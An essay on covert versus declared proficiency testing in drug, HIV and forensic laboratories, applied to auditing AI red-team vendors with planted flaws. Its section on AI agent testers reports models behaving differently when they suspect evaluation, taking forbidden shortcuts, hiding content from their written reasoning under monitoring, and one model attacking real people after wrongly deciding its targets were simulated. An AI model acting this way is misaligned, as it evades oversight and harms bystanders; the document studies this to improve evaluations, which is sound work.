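LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues published the first such comparison in 1977, and its design is still among the most convincing. In trials in 1973 and 1975, the laboratories received a declared set of samples while hospital administrators or doctors submitted an identical set as ordinary patients' specimens. In every case where the researchers had both results, the laboratories detected a larger percentage of the drugs in the declared samples. Since the two sets were equally difficult, the laboratories must have handled them differently.

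In a 1981 review of the CDC's results, Mason found that laboratories gave correct answers for 36% to 60% of the covert drug samples sent between 1973 and 1980, compared with 100% in declared tests by post and during inspections. Two laboratories that took part in two covert studies in 1980 gave wrong answers 64% and 41% of the time. Nearly all of these errors were false negatives, where the laboratory reported no drug when there was one, which is equivalent to a red-team report leaving out a planted flaw.

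*Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) covered a wider range of work, including blood lead and routine blood chemistry as well as drugs. Laboratories scored 27 percentage points lower in covert tests than their average in declared tests sent by post, and the CDC rated every laboratory's covert performance unacceptable. This comparison is less clean than LaMotte's because the average was built up over earlier declared tests. The CDC also aimed much of its programme at laboratories that had already done badly, so the participants may not have been typical.

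The problem also persisted as laboratories gained experience. Hansen, Caudill and Boone followed 13 drug laboratories from 1973 to 1981 and found no significant improvement in their results on covert tests, although testing methods advanced during those years. The laboratories again missed more drugs in covert tests than in declared ones. But the declared results came only from 1979 to 1981, so the researchers were partly comparing different years.

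### Why later gaps were smaller

By the late 1980s some comparisons gave very different results. In 1987 Frings, White and Battaglia tested how well laboratories subscribing to an American Association for Clinical Chemistry testing programme could detect five drugs in urine. The laboratories were right 99.2% of the time. Critics objected that the laboratories had known about the test, so the researchers repeated it covertly in 1989 and found that accuracy was 97%, 2.2 points lower.

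The gap between declared and covert results was smaller still for HIV tests. Damato and colleagues reported in 1988 that laboratories working for the US Army classified every declared sample correctly and 99.6% of the covert ones. The four errors among 1,098 covert samples were all false negatives.

In 1996, Schalla and colleagues divided each patient's specimen into three parts. The laboratory being tested received one part as an ordinary sample and another as a declared test, and a reference laboratory tested the third. Across 6,967 pairs of covert and declared parts, the laboratories got only the covert part wrong in 14 cases, only the declared part in 9, and both in 2. The error rate was 0.23% on covert parts (16 errors) and 0.16% on declared parts (11 errors). If knowing about the test made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would still occur by chance about 40% of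 the time. The study therefore gives little reason to think that laboratories did better on declared tests.

The dates don't neatly fit the explanation that laboratories simply improved. In 1979, when drug laboratories were doing very badly, Glenn and Hathaway found that a hospital chemistry laboratory measured covert samples about as accurately as declared ones. Around 1990, the fungus laboratories Reilly studied still made more errors on covert samples, though harder specimens may explain part of the difference.

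The kind of work probably matters more than the decade. An HIV test or a standard blood measurement follows a fixed procedure, often on a machine, and an analyst who tries harder can't change the result much. Identifying an unusual fungus takes judgement. So does looking for a drug without being told which one, because the laboratory has to choose what to look for and how sensitive the test should be. Mason noticed a similar pattern in tests where laboratories had to measure how much of a substance a sample contained. Most of the acceptable answers were for familiar substances, such as alcohol and common prescription drugs.

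The choice of test method still caused errors even where the overall gap was small. When Peddecord and colleagues tried out covert HIV testing, they found few errors in the analysis itself. All were false negatives, which they traced to cheaper, less sensitive tests. In Schalla's study, about half of the 61 disagreements with the reference laboratory came from differences in test kit sensitivity.

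Closer supervision may also have narrowed the gap. The Army rated its HIV laboratories on eight criteria, including their covert results. If the laboratories knew this, they had reason to treat every sample as a possible test, as a vendor might in an announced programme. Some of the worst laboratories also left. Two studies of declared testing programmes attributed much of the improvement to the accompanying training and to the withdrawal of laboratories that had done poorly. Such withdrawals can raise the average without any individual laboratory getting better.

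Covert testing is still useful when the gap in the analysis is small. Glenn and Hathaway's covert samples uncovered lost reports, misidentified specimens and tests that the laboratory had never run. Peddecord and colleagues also concluded that covert samples were most useful for finding problems outside the analysis. The retailer's vendor had a similar lapse when it saw the data permission at work but left it out of the report. A declared test might not reveal that lapse, because a vendor that expects a check has good reason to reread its notes.

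### Bad performers behind a good average

A small gap in percentage points can mean many more errors. In the two studies by Frings and colleagues, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97%, so the error rate rose from 0.8% to 3%. In 1,000 results, a client would get about 30 errors instead of 8. These accuracy figures also include correct reports that a drug was absent, whereas a find rate measures only how many of the flaws present were found, so the two aren't directly comparable.

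Averages can also hide a few very poor laboratories. In 1996 Reilly and colleagues sent 828 declared and covert blood samples to 22 laboratories that measured lead. Most laboratories did about equally well on both kinds. Six of the 22 scored above 80%, the US passing score, on the declared samples but below it on the covert ones. Two of those six scored more than 35 points higher on the declared samples.

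Suppose those two laboratories had gaps of 35 points and the other 20 had none. The average gap would be (2 × 35) ÷ 22, or about 3 points, and anyone who saw only the average would conclude that declared tests were nearly as good as covert ones. That conclusion would badly mislead a doctor who used one of the two laboratories. Buyers of AI red-teaming face the same problem because they hire only one or two vendors. Even if researchers found that AI vendors had a small gap on average, a buyer would still have a reason to check its own vendors.

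### The claim that blind testing cuts errors by 46%

Advocates of covert testing sometimes say that it also makes laboratories better. In *Blind testing in firearms*, an account of covert tests at a Houston forensic laboratory, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) write that blind testing can reduce error rates by as much as 46%, depending on bias and possible penalties. They attribute the figure to an analysis of proficiency testing. It comes from Cowan and Koppl (2011), who didn't study any laboratories in *An experimental study of blind proficiency tests in forensic science*.

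Cowan and Koppl had people play a game for money. One player, the sender, stood in for a forensic laboratory and reported information to another, the receiver, who stood in for a judge or jury. The experimenters gave senders a financial reason to report inaccurately, to imitate a laboratory's bias. They then introduced random audits and fined senders caught making a false report. The audits and fines reduced the senders' error rate by up to 46% and the receivers' by up to 26%, depending on the strength of the bias.

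The reduction is relative, so a sender who had made 50 errors in 100 reports would still make 27 after a 46% cut. It is also the best result among several conditions. The fine had to be large compared with what senders could gain, and the arithmetic shows why. In one condition, a false report earned the sender an extra $0.25 if nobody checked it and cost $5.25 if somebody did. The chance of an audit was 10%, so the average value of a false report was:

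0.9 × $0.25 − 0.1 × $5.25 = −$0.30

A sender who understood the odds would report accurately. A similar calculation for another condition gave +$0.15, so a false report still paid on average.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that people misreport less when they face random checks and a heavy fine. It can't show how many errors a real laboratory would avoid, because the senders misreported when they were paid to mislead, whereas laboratories also make mistakes through poor equipment, bad training or mixed-up samples, which a fine does little to prevent. The 46% measures how much behaviour improves under the threat of an audit, which is different from how much a declared test overstates performance.

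The game resembles an announced programme more than a single covert test, since the senders knew that audits might happen. A vendor that never suspects a planted flaw has no reason to work harder. The same arithmetic would apply to a vendor tempted to skimp. If one engagement in ten contained a planted flaw that was sure to expose careless work, careful work would pay better only if the vendor lost more than nine times what it saved by skimping when it was caught. A mildly critical email wouldn't cost the vendor that much, but losing a valuable client easily could.

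### What this means for AI red-teaming

There is no measured gap for AI red-team vendors, since nobody appears to have published a covert test of one.

The best-known AI exercise with a planted behaviour was declared. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The researchers called this a blind auditing game because the teams didn't know what the objective was. A laboratory would call it an open test, because the teams knew they were in an exercise. The result shows what skilled people can find when they know someone is watching and have good access, but it is weak evidence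 of what a vendor's testers would find on their fourth routine chatbot engagement of the month, when they may have only a chat window.

AI red-teaming seems more like a laboratory's search for an unnamed drug than an automated HIV test. Red-teamers decide what to try, how many times to try it and when to give up, so their effort can vary more. This is a reason to expect a noticeable gap between performance on declared tests and in routine work, but we can't estimate the size of the gap from it.

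A simple calculation suggests that the gap would also depend on the flaw. Suppose a vendor tries 60 relevant prompts in a declared test but only 20 in routine work, and each prompt has the same independent chance *q* of exposing the flaw. The chance of finding it in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. (The numbers of prompts are invented.)

| Chance that one prompt exposes the flaw | Found in declared test (60 prompts) | Found in routine work (20 prompts) | Gap |
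|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 points |
| 5% | 95% | 64% | 31 points |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2% | 4 points |

The vendor does three times as much work in the declared test in every row, but the results clearly show this only for the medium-difficulty flaw. Even a cursory search finds the easy flaw, and even a thorough one usually misses the hard flaw. So a buyer that plants only very easy or very hard flaws and finds little or no gap between declared and undeclared tests can't conclude that the vendor works equally hard in both.

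Real searches are less regular than this, because a tester who learns from each answer does better than one who sends prompts at random. Finding some flaws also takes insight more than persistence. If testers behaved like Klehe and Anderson's students, who worked harder but no more cleverly while watched, a declared test would raise the find rate mostly for flaws that can be found through repeated attempts. The retailer's heater gap might be such a flaw, but one exposed by combining two harmless-looking functions might not be.

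Automation could narrow the gap, because a program set to send 5,000 prompts won't send more during a declared test. But people at the vendor still set the budget, choose the attacks and decide how many results a person will read, and those decisions can change with the importance of the client. The gap could therefore be large even if the software ran the same way each time, for instance if an expert reviewed every result in the declared test but a junior employee only skimmed the most alarming ones in routine work.

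A buyer that wanted to measure a vendor's gap would need two engagements with the same price, hours, access and scope. It would prepare two sets of flaws that independent testers had found about equally difficult, and choose at random which set to use covertly. The covert engagement should come first, because a vendor that has just taken a declared test will watch for another. But the vendor may then do better on the declared test simply because it already knows the system. Using a different but comparable system for the declared test would reduce that problem, but would make it harder to judge whether the two sets of flaws are equally difficult.

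Few buyers will go to such lengths, but a declared test is still worth having without a covert one. Scurich and Albright compare proficiency testing to checking an instrument's calibration, where passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing rules out any claim to accuracy. A vendor that misses most of a fair set of flaws after a warning, with its best people on the job, is unlikely to do better in an ordinary week, so the buyer can turn it down without running a covert test.

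## How planted targets are disguised and how testers recognise them

A covert test measures routine work only if the testers believe it is routine. Once a tester realises that the flaw or the whole target is a plant, the engagement becomes more like a declared test, and the result may improve for that reason alone. The fullest record of how often this happens comes from a forensic laboratory in Texas, which began secretly adding false cases to its own workload in 2015.

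### False cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence for the city, most of it from the Houston Police Department. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre's quality division builds the false cases. The division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to the centre's executives. The programme is announced, meaning that analysts know it exists but not which cases belong to it.

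The division first studied real casework to learn which items, packaging, offences and request wording were typical. For each false case it takes a suspect's name from an online name generator, picks a Houston address from an online map, and gets a case number from the police department's own records system close to the date of the supposed offence. The evidence depends on the section:

- For toxicology, the division buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the supplier's label and seals the tubes in the kit that police use for suspected drunk drivers.
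- For seized drugs, it uses drugs that the police were going to destroy, or buys pure samples and dilutes them, and packs them in police envelopes.
- For fingerprints, staff volunteers handle objects such as tools and drink cans. The local fingerprint database holds volunteers' prints under five invented identities.
- For digital forensics, staff buy a phone and use it for calls, messages and web searches to fill it with data.

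The division then enters the item in the police evidence system, takes it to the police property room and requests an analysis. Analysts can see who made the request, so it has to come from a police officer. At first the division asked an officer to send it. After a software change in 2017, it could send requests in the names of several officers who had agreed to this. It tells the officer each time, in case an analyst rings with a question about the case. The centre also has case managers, who act as intermediaries between the people requesting tests and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes such a system as a precondition for blind testing.

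By 2018 each section's monthly target was 5% of the average number of cases it had completed per month the previous year. That came to 30 false drug cases, 14 toxicology cases and one firearms case a month. From September 2015 to December 2018 the division submitted 973 false cases. Analysts completed 901 of these, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 of the 901 as tests.

| Section | Completed | Recognised | Rate |
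|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint development | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Firearms verifications | 40 | not applicable | – |

The recognition rate should exclude the 40 verifications, in which a second firearms examiner repeated a comparison without seeing the first examiner's conclusion but knew it was a verification. Without them, analysts recognised 51 of 861 cases, or 5.9%. The rate varied widely between sections, although the smaller sections completed too few cases for their rates to be precise.

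The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because "satisfactory" was a broad category. An analyst could pass a fingerprint development case even if no print appeared, as long as they had used the right techniques in the right order. A firearms examiner could pass by answering "inconclusive" if the marks were too poor to support a firm answer. Neuman and colleagues, who followed the firearms tests to June 2021, found no false matches or false exclusions. But 225 of 558 determinations were inconclusive when a definite answer existed, including 106 of the 143 comparisons between items fired from different guns.

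Mistakes outside the analysis didn't count as failures either. In one drug case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and went ahead with a drug analysis that made the examination impossible. The centre added a third check. A buyer of AI red-teaming has to settle similar questions in its marking scheme, such as whether to count it as a find when the vendor reports that it "could not confirm" whether an agent can read other customers' orders.

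### What gave the false cases away

Many giveaways were small details. Toxicology analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing messily or with their other hand. Analysts also spotted packaging that didn't follow the property room's habits, so the division studied those habits more closely. Drugs made from a supplier's pure samples didn't look like the ones sold in Houston, and one firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection. The police helped with both problems by handing over drugs and guns they were about to destroy.

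Analysts recognised other planted cases because the division submitted similar ones together. Several toxicology kits with consecutive case numbers arrived at the same time, and their tubes went into the same batch. Spacing out the cases would remove that clue. Two drug analysts who worked near each other were testing portions of the same sample at the same time and noticed that their results were almost identical. Supervisors responded by giving planted drug cases to analysts who didn't work side by side.

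Fingerprint analysts thought some prints were "too good", and found prints on a crowbar in places where nobody using it would put their hands. Under the centre's written procedure, volunteers hold a tool as they would in normal use. Examiners recognised only one fingerprint comparison as a test. Its custody record, which lists everyone who has held the item, showed that the quality division had collected it from the property room. To avoid this, somebody whose name would normally be on the record has to collect the item.

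To disguise its tests, the division had to imitate so many common mistakes in packaging and labelling that Hundl and colleagues concluded real evidence contained far too many of them.

### Gift cards for correct guesses

The centre gave analysts a Starbucks gift card for correctly identifying a false case and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts had to explain their reasons, and the division used these to improve later cases. The managers feared that analysts would otherwise keep their discoveries to themselves.

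A wrong guess cost $1. If the card was worth $5 (an assumed value), analysts would gain on average by reporting any case they thought had more than a one-in-six chance of being false. About 5% of cases were false, so a random guess would lose 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $5 = $0.70 on average. The scheme therefore encouraged analysts to report moderate suspicions without rewarding them for accusing every case.

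The 51 correct guesses in 861 cases still don't establish the true recognition rate. Some analysts may have suspected a test but decided not to explain their suspicion for the reward of a coffee. If they silently recognised another 51 cases, the rate would be 102 out of 861, or 11.8%. Some correct guesses were also partly luck. One examiner said that a gun "smelled familiar" and was credited with a correct guess, although they had never handled the gun before. Hundl and colleagues don't say how many guesses were wrong, which would help to show how much luck was involved. They also found that the reward made analysts unusually alert to the programme, so people who weren't looking for tests might have noticed fewer.

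An AI red-team vendor has more reason than a salaried analyst to keep quiet about recognising a planted flaw, because the vendor can then work harder for the rest of the engagement and accept the credit. In an announced programme, the buyer could offer a bonus for identifying which flaws were planted, provided the vendor also reports each one as an ordinary finding.

### Asking the examiners about every case

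A Dutch study, *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018), measured suspicion more directly. For the study, the police made 21 false cases and submitted them to the Netherlands Forensic Institute over two years. Each contained cartridge cases, the metal casings a pistol ejects when it fires, and the examiners had to work out how many pistols had fired them. The police used 40 pistols and many brands of ammunition. They corroded some casings with salt water and drove a vehicle over others to make them look like evidence from a street.

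The institute told its examiners that an unknown number of tests might come from any source over an unspecified period. It attached a questionnaire to every case, real or planted, asking whether the examiner thought the case was a test and why.

| Examiner's answer | 21 tests | 779 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Believed it was a test | 3 | 8 |
| Believed it was a real case | 7 | 382 |
| Didn't know | 10 | 380 |
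| No valid answer | 1 | 9 |

The researchers report that the examiners could not distinguish 18 of the 21 tests from real cases. That is a fair summary, but the examiners took only seven of the tests for real cases and were unsure about ten. Being unsure wasn't a sign of suspicion, since they were also unsure about half or so of the real cases.

The police disguised eight of the 21 tests as cases from Caribbean islands with constitutional ties to the Netherlands. Seven of these convinced examiners that they were real, while none of the other 13 tests did. One of the islands, St Maarten, pays for its cases, so the organisers prepared a signed invoice, which unsuspecting staff at the institute approved. Examiners assumed that nobody would go to such trouble. Kerkhoff and colleagues acknowledged that the trick would stop working once examiners learned about it, so a buyer who explains a successful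 disguise to a vendor after a test may need a new one next time.

The examiners recognised three tests because each contained casings from several pistols of the same type. This combination is rare in real cases, but it tests whether an examiner can tell similar pistols apart. For the same reason, the Houston centre used two guns of the same class in about half of its firearms comparisons. A demanding test can therefore be easier to recognise than an ordinary one.

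Examiners' suspicions were also often wrong. Of the 11 cases they called tests, eight were real. Five of the eight had an odd case description, and two contained unusual evidence. If an AI tester dismissed a strange but genuine flaw as a plant, the client could lose an important finding. Vendors can guard against this by requiring testers to report every flaw, including any they think were planted.

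The institute keeps written background information in a sealed envelope until the examination is over, and examiners often answered the questionnaire after opening the envelope. Some of the suspicions they reported therefore came too late to affect their work.

### Cues in an AI engagement

Nobody has measured how red-team vendors recognise planted targets, so any list of cues for AI engagements has to be inferred from the laboratories' experience. The appliance retailer planted two flaws in a copy of its customer-service agent, an excessive data permission and a gap in the refusal rules. At least five cues could reveal to a vendor that these flaws were planted.

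Testers may suspect a planted target if their copy of the client's system shows no sign of real users. The copy itself won't seem odd, since many clients don't want strangers attacking the system their customers use. But if it holds 40 customers who each placed one order on the same afternoon, with no misspelt addresses, cancelled deliveries or angry messages, the testers will see that somebody made up the data. Made-up data proves little, since a careful client would also keep real customers' details out of an ordinary engagement, but it gives the testers a reason to look more closely.

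The retailer can invent customers whose records follow the same patterns as its real ones, such as the rise in orders before Christmas and the share of failed payments. It shouldn't give them an obvious surname like "Test", but it can list them in its sealed note. The Houston centre similarly tracked which gun had fired each bullet by marking the bullets with ultraviolet ink that the examiner couldn't see. The mark has to last, though. Houston staff forgot to mark some bullets, and the ink rubbed off others, which left 12 comparisons with no known answer.

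A wholly invented product is harder to disguise, because a tester can search the web and find no reviews, job advertisements or complaints. ANZPAA similarly advises against fake high-profile crimes, because examiners would wonder why the press hadn't covered them.

Another cue is a recent change that nobody can explain. A tester who can see the agent's settings may notice that the head of security widened the order permission three days before the engagement, outside the normal update schedule. That would be as revealing as the quality division's name on the Houston custody record. To avoid this, the retailer can have the engineer who usually edits permissions make the change in its copy some weeks earlier, along with a routine update. A vendor with only a chat window won't see the change at all.

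Testers may also recognise a planted flaw because it doesn't fit the rest of the system. An overly broad permission is an ordinary mistake, and a list of dangerous appliances that omits heaters could be an oversight, but an instruction telling the agent to explain how to bypass a heater's safety switch would look deliberate. Too many flaws can also look suspicious. ANZPAA recommends that a laboratory's tests match the mix of results in its real casework, where the laboratory knows that mix. Three obvious flaws in an otherwise well-defended system would be unusual. The buyer may have to accept a less informative flaw to keep the test secret.

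Odd requests during scoping could raise suspicion before the work begins. The retailer might ask for raw working notes for the first time, insist on knowing who will do the testing, or describe one area of the scope in unusual detail. ANZPAA warns that even a specialist phrase in a request can reveal a test. Dutch examiners often said they believed a case was real because it continued an earlier one, because the police had asked for other examinations too, or because they had been in touch with the people who submitted it. A planted flaw would therefore probably attract less suspicion in the third engagement of a continuing contract than in a small first order from a new client.

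Finally, the client's staff may reveal the test by answering too quickly or hinting at where to look. In an ordinary engagement, a question about permissions might go to a project manager, then to an engineer, and be answered the next day. If somebody sends a complete answer in five minutes, or asks on the third day whether anyone has looked at the order data, the testers may guess that a flaw has been planted. The retailer should send answers at its usual speed and through the usual person. ANZPAA recommends rotating the police officers who submit false cases so that examiners don't learn to associate tests with a particular officer or station. Similarly, if the retailer's head of security attends the opening meeting only when there is a planted flaw, the vendor will eventually notice.

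Testing the disguise beforehand is more reliable than checking it against a list of cues. The retailer could show an independent tester the planted permission and four past natural flaws of similar severity, and ask which one is the plant. A tester with no useful clue would be right one time in five. The retailer would need several testers to learn much from this, but even one who picks the plant immediately and explains why would give the retailer something to fix.

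### How recognition inflates the find rate

The effect of recognition on the result is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of planted flaws for which the tester recognises the test, *q*<sub>1</sub> the find rate when that happens, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the find rate when it doesn't. Then:

observed find rate = *r* × *q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*) × *q*<sub>0</sub>

Suppose a vendor's testers recognise 20% of the tests (*r*), find 95% of the flaws in those (*q*<sub>1</sub>), and find 60% in the others (*q*<sub>0</sub>). The buyer will measure a detection rate of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 67%, although the vendor finds only 60% of the flaws in work it believes to be routine. The measured rate is too high by *r* × (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>), here 0.2 × 35 = 7 percentage points. The excess would be only about 2 points at a recognition rate of 6%, close to Houston's, and 17.5 points at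 50%.

An excess of 7 points could reverse a ranking. A second vendor that never recognised a test and found 65% of the flaws would do better routine work than the first vendor, which finds 60%, but would score below the first vendor's 67%. Recognition also makes the declared-test gap look smaller. If the first vendor finds 95% of flaws in declared tests, its true gap is 95 − 60 = 35 points, but the buyer will measure 95 − 67 = 28.

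If the buyer knows *r* and *q*<sub>1</sub>, it can calculate the find rate for unrecognised tests as (0.67 − 0.2 × 0.95) ÷ 0.8 = 0.60. It could also leave out the tests that the vendor says it recognised, but any that the vendor recognised and didn't report would still inflate the find rate. If the testers report half of the tests they recognised, the remaining tests give a find rate of (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60) ÷ 0.9, or about 64%, which is still above 60%.

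Leaving out recognised tests can also make the result too low, because the best testers may be the most likely to recognise a plant. Suppose half of a vendor's testers find 80% of flaws in routine work and the other half find 40%, for an average of 60%. Each half faces 50 planted flaws. The stronger testers recognise 20 of theirs as plants, and the weaker ones recognise none. Without those 20, the stronger testers find 24 of their remaining 30 flaws, and the weaker ones find 20 of 50. The result is 44 out of 80, or 55%, because the buyer has left out some of the stronger testers' work. Kerkhoff and colleagues reported their results with and without the recognised tests, and a buyer should do the same.

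The formula still applies when recognition doesn't help the tester. A tester who decides that a planted flaw isn't a genuine problem may leave it out of the report, so *q*<sub>1</sub> could be lower than *q*<sub>0</sub>. Recognition can also come too late to affect a find. A tester who realises that the heater gap was planted only after finding it had no advantage in finding that flaw, but may then search harder for the data permission. In Houston, every completed case was satisfactory whether or not the analyst had recognised it, so the 51 recognised cases did not raise the score.

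### When the tester is an AI agent

Vendors increasingly use AI models to carry out attacks, and models often suspect that they are being tested. Nearly all the evidence of such suspicion comes from studies that evaluate the model's own behaviour, so applying it to a model that tests somebody else's system is an inference.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% figure is not a value for the recognition rate *r*.

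Anthropic has published a figure closer to that. It used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had therefore estimated something like *r* but not the difference between *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub>.

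A small experiment suggests that models can behave very differently when told they are being tested. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task built to tempt them into cheating, sometimes with an extra line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did so in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it work that out. But if an attacking agent behaved like Fable 5.2, it might skip promised checks in routine work and carry them out when it suspected a plant.

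Models also make the opposite mistake of taking something real for part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This is the most relevant evidence for red-teaming, because the model was doing an attacker's work. It suggests that an agent's written remark that "this is only a test" is poor evidence that it has recognised a test. It is also a reason to put firm technical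 limits on what a vendor's agents can reach, because an agent that mistakes a live system for an exercise may do real damage.

The agent's logs may also understate how often it recognises planted targets, because a buyer who searches them for remarks about tests will find only the suspicions the agent wrote down. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网科技 reports.

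*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how realistic tests look to AI models. The tests came from Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the users and software while another responds. The researchers showed the responding model a record of a Petri test beside a record of real use and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the test half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2%, GPT-5.5 1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. These models are older than Mythos 5.2, so current ones may be harder to deceive. But a model that can pick out the test when comparing two records may not have suspected anything while working. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the forced choice as close to an upper limit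 on awareness and unprompted remarks as a lower limit. The Dutch questionnaire and the Houston gift card differ in a similar way, since the Dutch institute asked about every case and the Houston centre waited for analysts to speak up.

To make the tests more convincing, the researchers had the scenario-writing model draft four versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticised each draft twice, and the most realistic version was used. The tests then won 26% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, 7% with Opus 4.8, 6% with GPT-5.5 and 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the model inside the software programmers use, with its normal instructions and tools. That raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% but left the other models tested at 3% or less. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, though the tests were still far from indistinguishable.

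As one would expect from the firearms examiners' experience, the scenarios drifted from the behaviour they were meant to test as they became more believable. Abrupt, obvious provocations disappeared, and harmful requests came up gradually within routine work. Some models behaved worse, but GPT-5.5 behaved better, partly because the realistic scenarios no longer contained the situations that had led it to take drastic action.

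In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's scenario-writing model a real software project as inspiration. In most conditions the tests already looked realistic, and the project made little difference to that. But in two of the four pairings of models, it sharply reduced cheating by the model under test, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. Buyers should therefore measure a planted flaw's difficulty again after disguising it, because realistic surroundings may have made it easier or harder to find.

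The most promising approach may be to start from real material. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins each test partway through a real coding session and has an AI model continue it, which largely preserves the realism of the original. ANZPAA similarly advises copying an old case and changing the details. The retailer could build its copy from real customer conversations with the personal details replaced, if it has the right to use them. If it used a language model to write all the conversations instead, the vendor's agent might detect the uniform style even if a human tester didn't.

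One advantage of AI testers for the buyer is that they can repeat the same job many times. If the retailer can get access to the vendor's agent, it could run the agent 100 times on the altered copy and tell it in half of the runs that somebody has planted flaws. The difference between the two find rates would give a rough estimate of *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>, which is almost impossible to measure with human testers because they remember the target. The estimate would be rough because an agent may suspect a plant even when nobody mentions one. It would also leave out the vendor's human staff, who decide which of the agent's findings reach the report.

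## What a few planted flaws can show about a vendor

A buyer can run an AI agent on the same target 100 times, but human testers do an engagement once, with room for only a few planted flaws. The appliance retailer planted two, and its vendor reported one. That is a find rate of 50%, but it is very weak evidence of how good the vendor is. A vendor that finds 90% of flaws on average would report exactly one of the two 18% of the time, and so would a vendor that finds 10%.

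### Three flaws out of three

Suppose a vendor finds all three planted flaws. If its true find rate is *f*, and its success with one flaw doesn't affect its chances with the others, the probability of this result is *f*<sup>3</sup>. That probability falls below 5% when *f* is less than 0.05<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 37%, which is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. The buyer has good evidence that the vendor finds more than 37% of such flaws, but can't tell whether the true figure is 50% or 95%.

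| Flaws planted, all found | Lower bound on the find rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty. Koehler (2011) notes in *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences* that an examiner who makes 100 comparisons without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 3%. He concludes that measuring each examiner's rate would take too many tests, and that testing should estimate a general rate for the field, which courts can then adjust for the examiner and the case.

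A general find rate for AI red-team vendors would help buyers in the same way, if one existed. To see how, suppose that half of all vendors find 90% of flaws and the other half find 60%. Before any test, a buyer has a 50% chance of having hired one of the better vendors. Three planted flaws change that chance as follows:

| Flaws found | Probability for a 90% vendor | Probability for a 60% vendor | Chance that the vendor is a 90% one |
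|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 21.6% | 77% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 43.2% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 28.8% | 9% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 2% |

A small test is better at exposing a poor vendor than at confirming a good one. A perfect score raises the buyer's confidence that a vendor is good only from 50% to 77%, because mediocre vendors often get one too. Two misses are much stronger evidence in the other direction, since good vendors rarely miss that many.

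### Telling two vendors apart

If a buyer plants three flaws with a 90% vendor and three with a 60% vendor, the worse vendor will score higher 7% of the time, and the two will tie 27% of the time. To compare them properly, the buyer might want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good vendors. The usual formula for the number of flaws per vendor gives:

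*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)]<sup>2</sup> ÷ 0.3<sup>2</sup> ≈ 32

Here 0.75 is the average of the two find rates and 0.3 is the difference between them. Smaller differences take far more flaws to detect. Distinguishing a vendor that finds 90% of flaws from one that finds 80% would take about 199 flaws per vendor.

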